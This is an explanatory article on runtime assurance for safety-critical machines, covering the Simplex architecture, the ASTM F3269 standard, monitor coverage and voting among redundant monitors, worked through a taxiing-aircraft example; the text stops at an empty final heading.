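# Safety Monitors in Runtime Assurance: Alerting an Operator or Switching Control Automatically

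## How runtime assurance works and where a person fits in

Runtime assurance is a method of keeping a machine safe while a controller that nobody has fully verified is running it. A monitor watches the machine, and when the machine is about to break a safety limit, a simpler, trusted controller takes over. The method grew out of control engineering and aerospace, and engineers have since applied it to aircraft, spacecraft, road vehicles, robot arms and walking robots. The unverified controller is usually software, often with machine learning inside it, but it can also be a person. A person can also be the operator who receives the monitor's report and decides what to do. Alternatively, the report can go straight to a switch that changes controllers automatically.

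### Controllers that nobody can verify in advance

Aviation normally relies on design-time assurance, which means showing before an aircraft enters service that each piece of hardware and software meets its requirements. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) note in their tutorial, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, that commercial aviation demands stringent evidence of safety for any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. Cofer (2020) writes in *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that engineers must show both that a system works and that it does nothing unexpected.

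*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a neural network that steers an aircraft along the ground. The network has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. It uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline (the cross-track error) and the angle between its nose and that line (the heading error). Each image is 360 by 200 pixels in three colour channels, which makes 216,000 numbers. Testing can cover only a tiny fraction of the images the camera might produce, and nobody knows how to specify, pixel by pixel, what a centreline looks like.

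The software downstream of the network is far easier to analyse. In the version that *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) examines, the steering angle is −0.74 times the estimated cross-track error minus 0.44 times the estimated heading error, a rule that an engineer can analyse on paper. But the rule relies on the network's estimates, so a wrong estimate steers the aircraft towards the wrong place. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) traced some failures of a taxiing network to a runway marking that the network misidentified as the centreline. The aircraft also failed from a wider range of starting positions on the right of the centreline than on the left, because the camera was on the right wing and had a poorer view from that side.

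Better verification tools may narrow the gap. He, Schumann and Yu, of NASA and Boeing, judged in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* that methods for checking deep neural networks were still at an early stage and often gave only weak guarantees. But such tools will never be able to verify some components. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) gives the example of a surgical patient who controls a morphine pump with a push-button. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump as a whole has to be certifiably safe whatever the patient does.

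### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha uses sorting to show how a system can safely use a program that nobody can prove correct. An engineer has a slow program that provably sorts a list correctly and a fast one without such a proof. The engineer lets the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or alter items, and then checks whether the result is in order, which takes very little time. The slow program runs only if the fast one returns a wrong answer or returns nothing before a timer runs out, so the output is always correct and usually comes quickly.

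Controlling a physical machine is harder, since there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is "correct". Sha argues that it is enough to determine that the machine, after obeying the command, will still be in a condition from which the simple controller can keep it stable. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller written for that aircraft and a secondary one based on the older 747's control laws, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Under the sophisticated controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle.

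This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, presented it as a way to upgrade control software while the plant keeps running, and demonstrated it on a vapour deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing. Sha, a co-author, brought it to aerospace in a 2001 article whose title, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", became the field's slogan. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

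### One cycle, step by step

A Simplex system runs the same short loop over and over while the machine operates:

1. Sensors deliver the machine's current state, and a checking stage flags or drops readings that make no sense, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees.
2. The primary controller proposes a command.
3. The monitor works out where that command would take the machine, and tests whether the recovery controller could still keep it safe from there.
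4. If it could, the switch passes the command through unchanged. If it could not, the switch sends the recovery controller's command instead.

The test in step 3 is stricter than checking whether anything has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, but no controller can prevent the crash.

Their model of a car approaching a wall also shows when the monitor has to act. The car can accelerate or brake at no more than 1 m/s², so at distance *d* from the wall and speed *v*, it can stop in time only if *v*² ≤ 2*d*. At 8 m and 3.9 m/s, the car is safe, since *v*² is 15.21 and 2*d* is 16. Now the primary controller proposes full acceleration. A tenth of a second later, the car would be 7.605 m away at 4.0 m/s, so *v*² would be 16 and 2*d* only 15.21. The monitor must reject the command now,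 even though the collision would still be almost two seconds away, because after a tenth of a second of acceleration even full braking would be too late to prevent it.

Real monitors need more margin than this because sensors, computation and switching all take time. In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues used a computer proof tool to prove a similar braking system safe. In attempting the proof, they found how often the monitor had to sample the car's state. They also note that the whole scheme assumes that the monitor detects trouble early enough for a recovery to work and that the recovery controller can be trusted. If both assumptions hold, the primary controller can be a black box, and its developers can revise it without repeating the whole safety case.

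Some runtime assurance systems adjust the command slightly instead of replacing it. These filters often have no clear moment of takeover at which to alert an operator or ask permission, so the choice between alerting and switching arises mainly with Simplex designs.

### The names in the aviation standard

The standards body ASTM International set out the architecture for aircraft in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, the current edition, from 2021). The standard covers the same parts under more formal names.

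| Plain name | Name in F3269-21 | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Primary controller | Complex Function | Runs the machine in normal use, without accepted evidence of its safety |
| Recovery controller | Recovery Function | Keeps the machine in a safe state, perhaps with reduced performance |
| Monitor | Monitor Subfunction | Checks one condition |
| Monitor ensemble and its arbitration | Safety Monitor, including an Arbitrator | Settles on exactly one source of commands |
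| Switch | RTA Switch | Connects that source to the machine |
| Data-checking stage | Input Manager | Supplies the other parts with data they can trust |
| Trigger threshold | Safety Monitor Trigger Threshold | Marks where the recovery controller takes over |
| Safety limit | Predefined Bounds | Marks where the runtime assurance system has failed |

The fourth row can confuse a newcomer because a "Safety Monitor" in the standard may contain many monitors in the everyday sense, together with the rule that reconciles them. Older and related work uses other terms for the same parts. Sha's 2001 article has a high-performance and a high-assurance subsystem, and Slagel and colleagues have an advanced and a reversionary controller.

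ASTM calls the space between the trigger threshold and the safety limit the Recovery Region, and the recovery controller has to act within it. Designers therefore plan for the system to cross the threshold as an ordinary event, but crossing the limit is a failure. ASTM also advises designers against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed primary controller.

### Places for a person

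ASTM allows a human to serve as either the primary or the recovery controller. In its worked example of a ground collision avoidance system, the pilot is the unverified component because, although a licence is evidence of competence, a licensed pilot may still become disoriented or lose consciousness. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe the reverse arrangement in *ASTM F3269*, a commentary on the draft of the current edition. An automatic recovery controller backs up a machine-learning autopilot, and the pilot backs up both and can disengage the autopilot or take the yoke. They add that flight-test programmes for autonomous vehicles commonly keep a human safety pilot to take over if anything unforeseen happens.

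ASTM defines a recovery controller as a component with sufficient evidence behind it, and requires its output to be ready at the moment it is selected. A pilot who has been looking elsewhere for ten minutes has no output ready. Calling a person the recovery controller therefore means claiming that the person will be attentive and quick enough to take over, and that claim needs evidence as much as any claim about software does.

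A person may also supervise without steering. Hobbs and colleagues say the supervisor may be able to turn the system off, change its sensitivity or start a recovery by hand. To start a recovery at the right time, the supervisor has to know what the monitors have found, which depends on how the designer uses their reports. Slagel and colleagues mention two uses, triggering an action and alerting a user, but it helps to split these into five.

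| Output | What the operator receives | Who has control if the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | Nothing until someone reads the record | Primary controller |
| Alert | A warning, with no action attached | Primary controller |
| Ask for consent | A proposed recovery to approve | Primary controller |
| Act unless vetoed | Notice of a recovery and a short time to stop it | Recovery controller, once the time runs out |
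| Act and inform | News of a recovery already under way | Recovery controller |

The large step on this scale is between asking for consent and acting unless vetoed. The operator may see nearly the same message in both cases, but silence prevents the switch in the first and allows it in the second. A request for consent therefore offers no protection if the operator is most likely silent because they are overloaded or unconscious. But if the most likely reason is that the operator has seen the report and knows it is wrong, a system that acts unless vetoed switches control unnecessarily when the operator misses the veto.

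One system can combine several of these outputs. The F-16's automatic ground collision system, for instance, records each recovery, tells the pilot when it begins and ends, and lets the pilot interrupt it. A designer can also set an early threshold that triggers an alert and a later one that triggers a switch.

### Misses and three kinds of unwanted report

A *miss* is a real hazard that the monitor fails to report in time, so a report that arrives too late for recovery still counts as a miss. A *false alarm* is a report when no hazard is present. A false alarm that moves control to the recovery controller is a *false switch*. The monitor's error is the same whether it alerts an operator or switches control, but a false alert makes the operator glance at a display, while a false switch may stop an aircraft on an active runway.

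A *nuisance alarm* is a correct alert that the operator does not need. Suppose the rule is to report whenever an aircraft is more than a metre from the centreline, and the operator deliberately steers that far to avoid a puddle. To prevent such alarms, the designer would have to change the rule or give the monitor more information about what the operator intends. A more accurate sensor would not prevent them.

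For a given monitor, adjusting the trigger threshold to reduce misses usually increases false alarms, and the right balance depends on how much harm each does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast aircraft with lifts. A lift door closing on a passenger is a serious miss, while a needless stop makes people take the stairs, so a lift's designer can accept many false alarms. In an aircraft, a needless recovery interrupts the mission and erodes the pilot's confidence. ASTM recommends that designers set an acceptable false-alarm rate and include it in the specification of the whole aircraft or system, but it doesn't prescribe a figure.

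### Several monitors, and a taxiing aircraft

A system can use several monitors in two ways. Redundant monitors check for the same hazard by different means, to help confirm whether it is really there. Other monitors each check for a different hazard, such as terrain or the edge of permitted airspace. Two of their warnings may be correct at once, and the difficulty is then choosing a recovery. ASTM recognises both uses, noting that extra monitors can widen the range of conditions covered or raise the level of assurance. Nagarajan and colleagues likewise distinguish monitors that vote from monitors that call for different recoveries. Voting suits redundant monitors but would be dangerous for monitors of different hazards, because a correct terrain warning could be outvoted.

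Both a single monitor and an ensemble of monitors can trigger either an operator alert or an automatic switch, although discussions sometimes treat ensembles and automatic switching as alternatives. The designer therefore decides separately how to combine the monitors' reports and whether a person or a switch acts on the result. Ancel et al. (2024) flew small drones with a monitoring architecture that could carry out a contingency either automatically or through the pilot.

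The taxiing aircraft can illustrate both questions. Researchers have used this problem as a test case for years, and *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) still does. The hazard analysed in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) is a lateral runway excursion, in which the aircraft leaves the side of the runway. Its causes include a controller malfunction and markings that the camera cannot see. Boeing's main requirement for an early version of the network was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

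In the running example, the network and its steering rule together form the primary controller. The recovery controller brakes the aircraft to a stop. An operator sits in the cockpit, does not steer in normal running, and can take over. Three redundant monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline:

- Monitor A compares a satellite position with a surveyed map of the airport.
- Monitor B finds the painted line with conventional image processing, using a second camera.
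- Monitor C works from wheel speed and inertial sensors, counting forward from the last confirmed position.

Each of the three monitors reports when its estimate exceeds 1.0 m, and the safety limit is Boeing's 1.5 m. The monitors, their threshold and all their performance figures from here on are invented for illustration.

Even in this simple set-up, a person may have very little time to react. An aircraft pointing 5 degrees away from the line at 5 m/s, the taxiing speed in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, drifts sideways at about 0.44 m/s and covers the half-metre between threshold and limit in a little over a second. At 25 knots, the speed in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, it covers the same distance in less than half a second. The person has even less time than this because the brakes need part of that interval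 to work.

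## Choosing the monitors and finding the gaps between them

The three monitors on the taxiing aircraft all estimate its distance from the centreline. None of them checks whether the runway is too wet for hard braking, whether the camera lens is dirty, or whether the current image resembles anything in the network's training data. To decide what else to monitor, a designer needs to know what each kind of monitor can detect. The designer then needs to check the aircraft's expected operating conditions for any in which a failure would go unnoticed or braking would come too late.

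### What each kind of monitor can detect

Cofer sorts monitors by where their data comes from: the learned component's inputs, its internal state, its outputs, or the state of the whole machine. A monitor of the machine's state comes closest to measuring the hazard itself. Like the monitor in the Simplex loop, it checks whether the predicted state is within the safety envelope, the set of states from which the machine can still recover. In Cofer's taxiing demonstration, the system predicts where the aircraft would stop, and slows or halts the aircraft if that point is too far from the centreline. This works whether the network, the steering or a gust of wind caused the drift. But the prediction needs a position estimate and a model of how the aircraft moves, and an error in either can hide a real drift.

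Limits and consistency checks on the controller's output are simpler. He and colleagues require the taxiing network's heading estimate to stay within 10 degrees of zero, ignore excursions shorter than two seconds, and suggest a further limit of three such excursions in 20 seconds. An engineer can write these rules without understanding the network. They catch wild or flickering values but not a wrong answer that looks reasonable, so a network that steadily follows the wrong runway marking could pass all of them.

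Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs compare each new image with the training data. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes one that uses a second neural network, which learns to compress and rebuild the training images. This network rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as a score for unfamiliarity. The monitor then calculates what fraction of a set of held-back calibration images scored at least as high. A single fraction may be very small by chance, so the monitor combines several and reports once the combined evidence is strong enough. It will not react when the taxiing network misreads a familiar-looking image.

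A component's own confidence is convenient to monitor because many networks already produce a score with each answer. But Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, point out that an object detector's confidence scores only determine which detections pass a threshold. They don't measure how many real objects the detector is missing in current conditions, such as fog. Monitor names can also mislead. Cofer's "confidence monitor" detects unfamiliar inputs by checking whether the input resembles the training data.

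Health monitors check the sensors and computers. One common technique, which ASTM calls dynamic consistency, tests whether independent measurements agree with a known model of behaviour. If the wheels are turning at 5 m/s but the satellite position has not changed for three seconds, either a sensor has failed or the wheels are slipping. A health monitor does not detect a fault when a working camera is pointed at faded paint.

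Finally, a monitor can check the assumptions behind a design-time proof. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, notes that formal guarantees hold only under their stated assumptions, and lists sensor drift, communication delay and insufficient braking among the things that can break them. For example, a proof that a vehicle always stops in time might assume braking at 1 m/s². On ice the vehicle may not be able to brake that hard, so it could crash even though the proof is valid. A monitor could measure the deceleration whenever the vehicle brakes and report when it falls short. A monitor can also use the time of day. He and colleagues found that their taxiing network, trained only on bright images, performed satisfactorily only between about 9 am and 1 pm, and they included the time of day among the monitor's signals. The weakness of assumption monitors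 is that they can check only assumptions somebody has written down.

### Checking every operating point

ASTM defines *monitor coverage* as all the conditions that at least one monitor covers, and *recovery coverage* as the same for recovery controllers. The system as a whole covers only the conditions that fall under both. Nagarajan and colleagues describe how a designer works this out:

1. List the operating points at which the primary controller is meant to work, in whatever dimensions matter, such as speed or sensor range.
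2. For each point, find a monitor that can detect misbehaviour there and trigger a suitable recovery.
3. For each point, find a recovery controller that can keep the machine safe.
4. If either is missing, develop one or forbid operation at that point.

Step 2 requires a suitable recovery because a monitor can work at a point without triggering the recovery that would work there. For example, the only monitor that works in rain might trigger hard braking, which makes the aircraft skid on a wet runway. Gentle braking would work, but only a monitor that fails in rain can trigger it. The aircraft is therefore unprotected on the wet runway, even though it has a working monitor and a suitable recovery.

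For the taxiing aircraft, braking has to work within the half-metre between the 1.0 m threshold and the 1.5 m limit. Suppose that 0.3 seconds pass between crossing the threshold and full braking, and that the brakes then slow the aircraft at a rate *a*. If the aircraft is moving at speed *v* and keeps pointing at an angle *θ* away from the centreline, then before it stops it drifts sideways by

(0.3*v* + *v*²/2*a*) × sin *θ*.

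In the table, *a* is 3 m/s² on a dry runway and 1.5 m/s² on a wet one. These braking figures are also invented.

| Operating point | Monitors that can detect the drift | Drift before stopping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, 5 m/s, heading error 5° | A, B and C | 0.49 m | Allow |
| Dry, 5 m/s, heading error 10° | A, B and C | 0.98 m | Add a monitor that triggers braking when the heading error passes 5° |
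| Wet, 5 m/s, heading error 5° | A and C, and B if the paint is visible | 0.86 m | Limit speed to 3.5 m/s, which reduces the drift to 0.45 m |
| Dry, 25 knots, heading error 5° | A, B and C | 2.74 m | Forbid |
| As in the first row, but with hidden paint and no satellite signal | C, until its accumulated error grows too large | 0.49 m | Allow briefly, then stop |

In the middle three rows, the monitors detect the drift but the recovery fails, so a fourth or fifth position monitor would not help. The first row passes by a centimetre, and a real design would need a larger margin because the monitors' estimates have errors. The results also depend on the safety limit. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* uses a limit of 2 m on either side of the centreline for its aircraft, and the second and third rows would pass under that limit.

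The procedure's greatest weakness is probably that it can only find gaps at operating points that are on the list. Few designers would think to list a time of day, such as 3 pm. In a flight simulator, He and colleagues searched for problems with a statistical tool that concentrates its trials near the boundary between safe and unsafe runs. When they added the time of day to the search, they found that by mid-afternoon the aircraft's own shadow was in the picture, which the network's training had not prepared it for.

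### Many small monitors or one large one

A designer can cover the list with many small monitors, each for a single hazard, or with one comprehensive monitor that takes in all the data and produces a single output. In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog argue against a single "mother of all" monitor, on the grounds that several simple systems are more robust and easier to verify than one complex system. Their design, which grew out of NASA's work on collision avoidance, has separate functions for terrain, other aircraft, airspace boundaries and forced landings.

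Separate monitors are easier to verify than one comprehensive monitor. Suppose there are five hazards, with ten cases to distinguish for each. Five separate monitors need 50 checks in total, while a single monitor whose verdict can depend on all five hazards at once has 100,000 combinations to check. Separate monitors also isolate faults. If the terrain monitor has a defect, the airspace monitor still works, and engineers can tell from the record which one failed. A defect in a comprehensive monitor might disable protection against every hazard at once.

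Ancel (2022), writing about small drones, states that a monitor must be independent of the system it watches, less complex, and less likely to fail. This requirement also favours small monitors, because a comprehensive monitor of a learned controller can easily become as complicated as the controller. Cofer asks whether designers can always find monitors that are easier to verify than the learned component. This is a serious worry for camera images. Koutsoukos's monitor for unfamiliar images, for example, is itself a neural network.

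But partitioning has drawbacks. Separate monitors can trigger different recoveries at once, so Hook and Skoog accept that their approach needs a switch with several positions and rules for ranking the consequences. Those rules need verification too, so partitioning saves less work than the comparison of 50 with 100,000 suggests. Small monitors can also miss a combination of problems, such as slightly poor braking with a slightly large heading error, when neither crosses its own threshold. And some monitors need information from outside their hazard. For example, the lens-dirt monitor from He and colleagues has to distinguish dirt from nightfall.

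Separate monitors are easiest to justify when hazards have different signals and need different recoveries, as terrain and airspace boundaries do. Braking and heading are less suited to separate monitors because the danger from one depends on the other, so a monitor that predicts the stopping position should use both.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

The most important thing to monitor in the taxiing network is whether its current answer is right. No monitor measures this directly, because it would need the right answer for comparison. Designers therefore often monitor whether the input is unusual, and hope that unusual inputs and wrong outputs coincide.

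Similar image faults often affect a system differently. He et al. simulated dirt on the camera lens by blacking out parts of the image. In many parts of the image the dirt did no harm, but near the horizon and close to the front wheel it could make the system fail. A monitor that stopped the aircraft for every speck would cause many false alarms, so theirs weighs each obstruction by its location. Becker et al. compared 17 kinds of image damage and found that knowing whether two kinds belonged to the same family, such as blur or weather, was almost useless for predicting whether they affected a person detector in the same way.

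Missing a network's mistake is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. The network that mistook another marking for the centreline did so on an ordinary runway, so a monitor for unfamiliar inputs might not have detected a problem.

One response is to make the input monitor more selective. Koutsoukos multiplies the rebuilding error by a map of the parts of the image that affect the network's answer, so that unusual content elsewhere counts for less. Another is to monitor the network's errors directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) raises an alarm when a model performs much worse than it did under the original conditions, not merely when the data has changed. This is closer to what a designer wants, but it requires an estimate of performance in service. On a taxiing aircraft, that means an independent measurement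 of position, such as monitor A's. A monitor that examines only the network therefore can't easily replace the independent position monitors.

### How detection and false alarms change with conditions

Monitors of learned components make many errors even in favourable conditions. Koutsoukos's slides report a test of a monitor trained on 23,403 airport images of aircraft and ground vehicles. It had to distinguish 1,135 images of people, a category absent from its training data, from 3,249 images of familiar categories. The area under its ROC curve was about 0.85, which means it gives a random unfamiliar image a higher score than a random familiar one about 85% of the time. At that level of performance, a monitor checking several images a second would make many mistakes.

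Changing conditions add another problem, because a threshold that suits one kind of image may not suit another. Becker and colleagues ran a fixed person detector on 1,650 photographs, some clean and some artificially damaged. The confidence threshold that best balanced missed people against false detections was about 0.27 for clean images and 0.05 for pixelated ones. With the clean-image threshold applied to every image, the detector found 51.2% of the people and made 0.148 false detections per image. When a monitor judged the conditions from each image and reset the threshold, the detector found 56.6% of the people but made 0.327 false detections per image.

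They also set the monitor a limit of 0.1 false detections per image. Before they calibrated it to meet this limit, it exceeded the limit in an average of 10.3 of the 18 conditions. After calibration it stayed within the limit in all 18, though they warn that it may not do so under other kinds of change. The damage was also synthetic, so real fog or a real dirty lens might have different effects.

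Several other tests from 2026 concern vision-language-action models, neural networks that control a robot directly from camera images and a written instruction. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the alarm threshold by conformal prediction. The method records the highest uncertainty score in each of a set of successful runs, then picks the threshold from the sorted scores. With 99 runs, for example, using the 90th smallest score as the threshold gives a new successful run at most a 10% chance of causing a false alarm.

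This guarantee is narrow. It covers false alarms but not misses, so a monitor that never reported anything would satisfy it. It also applies only to successful runs in the same conditions as the calibration runs. When the researchers used the threshold on altered tasks, they could measure its performance but not guarantee it. Similarly, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges that the assumption behind its own guarantee holds only approximately on tasks that were not in the calibration data.

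Whether a false-alarm rate is per run or per reading also matters. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from a clean run, so about 5% of the readings in that run exceed it. For a monitor that takes ten readings a second, that is about 30 readings a minute, although many of them may belong to the same alarm.

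A monitor can also keep learning after it enters service. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), false alarms stayed near the 10% target right after conditions changed. In one set of runs, when each failed run was paired with a successful one, a monitor that kept learning scored the failed run higher in 85.0% of pairs, compared with 75.5% for a monitor that had stopped learning. This advantage appeared only as the learning monitor received the outcomes of more runs. Engineers can let a robot arm fail many times to collect those outcomes, but they shouldn't let an aircraft leave the runway even once. Changing a monitor in service also undermines the evidence that engineers gathered when they verified it.

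Some monitors compare a whole batch of images with the training data instead of judging each image separately. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), detection generally improved as the batch grew, although one statistical test did well even with the smallest batch. The study's timings exclude the time spent collecting images. At ten images a second, a batch of 50 takes five seconds to collect, while the taxiing aircraft can cross its half-metre margin in little more than one second. A batch monitor could reasonably alert the operator when the light has become too poor for the network, but it would be far too slow to trigger the brakes.

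### What a monitor's specification must contain

After choosing a monitor, the designer should specify exactly what it does and what has to happen next. The table gives the specification for the heading monitor added as a result of the coverage check.

| Item | Entry for the heading monitor |
|---|---|
| Condition | Heading error is too large for safe braking while automatic taxiing is on |
| Signal | Inertial heading compared with the surveyed direction of the runway; loss of the signal counts as a report |
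| Update rate | 10 readings per second |
| Threshold | 5°, on a single reading |
| Required response | Brake to a stop |
| Deadline | Full braking within 0.3 seconds |
| Responsible party | The automatic switch, which also informs the operator |

The condition includes the operating mode because a rule that makes sense in one mode can be wrong in another. For example, the 5 m/s limit used by He and colleagues applies only while the aircraft is taxiing under automatic control. Without that restriction, the monitor would flag every take-off as a violation.

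The update rate, threshold and deadline have to be compatible. He and colleagues typically run their monitoring software at one or ten readings per second. At one per second, the aircraft could drift 0.44 m between readings, which is nearly the whole margin. At ten per second, the wait is at most 0.1 seconds, leaving 0.2 seconds for computing, switching and applying the brakes. Any rule for ignoring brief excursions also adds delay. A two-second filter might suit a flickering network output, but here the aircraft would drift 0.87 m before the monitor reported it.

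ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), a marked-up comparison of the standard's two editions, reproduces the 2017 edition's list of delays to add up. The list includes delays in the sensors, data checks, monitor, switch and recovery controller, as well as the vehicle's response time and that of any person in the chain. The 2017 edition required the trigger threshold to allow for every delay between the switch command and the recovery action.

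Designers have reason to settle the last entry, the responsible party, early. As *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* observes, detecting an unfamiliar input helps only if something downstream acts on it. The response can be mild. Cofer's system can order the aircraft to slow down instead of halting, which shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate. Monitors for unfamiliar images raise many false alarms, so slowing down may be the only automatic response to these monitors that the aircraft's users would tolerate.

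## Combining the monitors' outputs into one decision

The heading monitor's specification allows a single monitor to trigger the brakes. The three position monitors need a further rule because they all detect the same hazard. Monitor A uses satellite position, monitor B uses image processing, and monitor C uses wheel speed and inertial sensors. The designer has to decide in advance what the aircraft does if only one of them reports a drift.

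### Three voting rules

The simplest rules count how many of the three monitors report a drift. "Any" requires one report before acting, "two of three" requires two, and "all" requires three. Suppose that each monitor misses 5% of real drifts and gives one false alarm per 100 hours of taxiing. Suppose also, for now, that their errors are independent, so when one monitor misses a drift, the other two are no more or less likely to miss it.

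With *p* = 0.05 as the chance that one monitor misses a drift, the rules miss as follows:

- "Any" misses only if all three monitors miss, which has probability *p*³ = 0.000125, or 0.0125%.
- "Two of three" misses if at least two monitors miss, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%.
- "All" misses if even one monitor misses, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³ = 0.143, or about 14%.

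For false alarms, the designer also has to define when two reports coincide. Suppose they coincide if they fall in the same minute. A monitor with one false alarm per 100 hours has a 1 in 6,000 chance of giving one in a given minute. Under "any", the three monitors' rates add up to 3 false alarms per 100 hours. Under "two of three", each of the three pairs of monitors has a 1 in 36 million chance of a coincidence in a given minute, which makes one false alarm per 12 million minutes, or 200,000 hours. Under "all", there is one false alarm per 3.6 billion hours.

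A false alarm every 33 hours might be tolerable if the aircraft only slows down, but probably not if it stops on an active runway. "Two of three" looks like the obvious choice for stopping the aircraft because it misses few drifts and almost never raises a false alarm.

But waiting for a second report takes time. If monitor B reports 0.3 seconds after monitor A, an aircraft moving at 5 m/s with a heading error of 5 degrees drifts another 0.13 m in that time. In the coverage check, braking from that state left only about a centimetre to spare. To make up for the wait, the designer would have to lower the monitors' thresholds, which would increase each monitor's false alarms.

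The designer of a two-of-three rule also has to decide how to count a broken monitor. Suppose the aircraft loses its satellite signal and monitor A stops working. If the loss counts as a report, one more report from B or C is enough, and the system misses 0.25% of drifts but gives 2 false alarms per 100 hours. If the loss counts as no report, both B and C have to report, and the system misses almost 10% of drifts.

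### What shared failures do to the figures

Now suppose that all three monitors share 10% of their misses and false alarms. All three then miss the same 0.5% of drifts, and each misses a further 4.5% independently. They also all give the same false alarm once per 1,000 hours, in addition to their separate ones.

| Rule | Misses if independent | Misses with 10% shared | False alarms if independent | False alarms with 10% shared |
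|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.0125% | 0.5% | 3 per 100 hours | 2.8 per 100 hours |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1 per 200,000 hours | 1 per 1,000 hours |
| All | 14% | 13% | 1 per 3.6 billion hours | 1 per 1,000 hours |

"Any" now misses about 40 times as many drifts as before, and "two of three" gives about 200 times as many false alarms. No voting rule can remove the shared errors, because all three monitors vote the same way when one occurs. "All" also loses its one advantage, since it now gives about as many false alarms as "two of three", and it misses about 12 times as many drifts.

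Adding monitors that share the same misses hardly helps. A fourth such monitor would reduce misses under the "any" rule from 0.509% to 0.500%, while halving the shared misses would reduce them to about 0.26%. A designer with money for one improvement should therefore usually spend it on making the existing monitors less alike.

Shared failures have several common causes:

- **Shared sensors and data.** If monitor A supplied the position from which monitor C counts forward, and it was a metre out, monitor C starts with the same error.
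- **Shared training data.** Two networks with different designs may both misread afternoon shadows if their developers trained them on the same morning images.
- **Shared specifications.** All three monitors report at 1.0 m. If that threshold is too late for a wet runway, all three will report too late, even though each is working exactly as specified.

Several systems have failed in flight because of a wrong assumption in the specification. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) recounts how a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made a series of wild excursions in 2005. The unit that supplied its motion data had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but the restart procedure assumed there would be at most one. On an Airbus A300 in 1997, the display software treated a real roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset itself, which blanked the pilots' instruments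 while they were trying to recover from the roll.

Monitors can also fail together without sharing any parts, because some situations are difficult for all of them. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues study this effect in diverse systems in *The impact of ‘difficulty’ variation on the probability of coincident failure*. Suppose that 90% of drifts are easy, and each monitor misses 1% of them. The other 10% happen in heavy rain, and each monitor misses 41% of those. Each monitor still misses 5% overall, so an engineer who measured only that rate would not detect the effect. If the misses are independent within each group, "any" now misses 0.69% of drifts, about 55 times the figure for full independence, and "two of three" misses 3.7%.

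### Evidence from diverse software

In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, which run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer. Engineers have long hoped that the versions would fail independently, but they may contain similar faults. The approach came partly from hardware, where redundancy works well because parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the same conclusion does not immediately follow for software, whose failures come from design faults that every copy of a program shares.

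In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately developed versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 such versions on a million tests each, and many failed on the same inputs. Ganssle, who writes about embedded systems, quotes their conclusion that a model based on independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level". Knight and Leveson limited this conclusion to the particular problem in their experiment and attached many other caveats.

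Diversity can still help, even though the experiment refutes the assumption that failures are independent. In the taxiing example with shared failures, the "any" rule still misses only a tenth as many drifts as a single monitor. Multiplying the three miss rates would give a much lower figure, but that calculation wrongly assumes independence. Rushby adds that even identical units usually have slightly different internal states and sensor inputs, so a fault that disables one may leave another working.

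Engineers also can't easily establish independence by testing. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need. In the taxiing example, engineers would have to run the system for several times 200,000 hours to confirm a rate of one false alarm per 200,000 hours, which is already almost 23 years.

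Language models have revived this question by making programs cheap to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that cost used to be a major obstacle, since *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as one, and that people are now experimenting with many implementations of the same specification. These versions may not be diverse, however. If one language model writes them all, they share its training data as well as the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson's human programmers shared only the specification.

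### A channel that may be perfect

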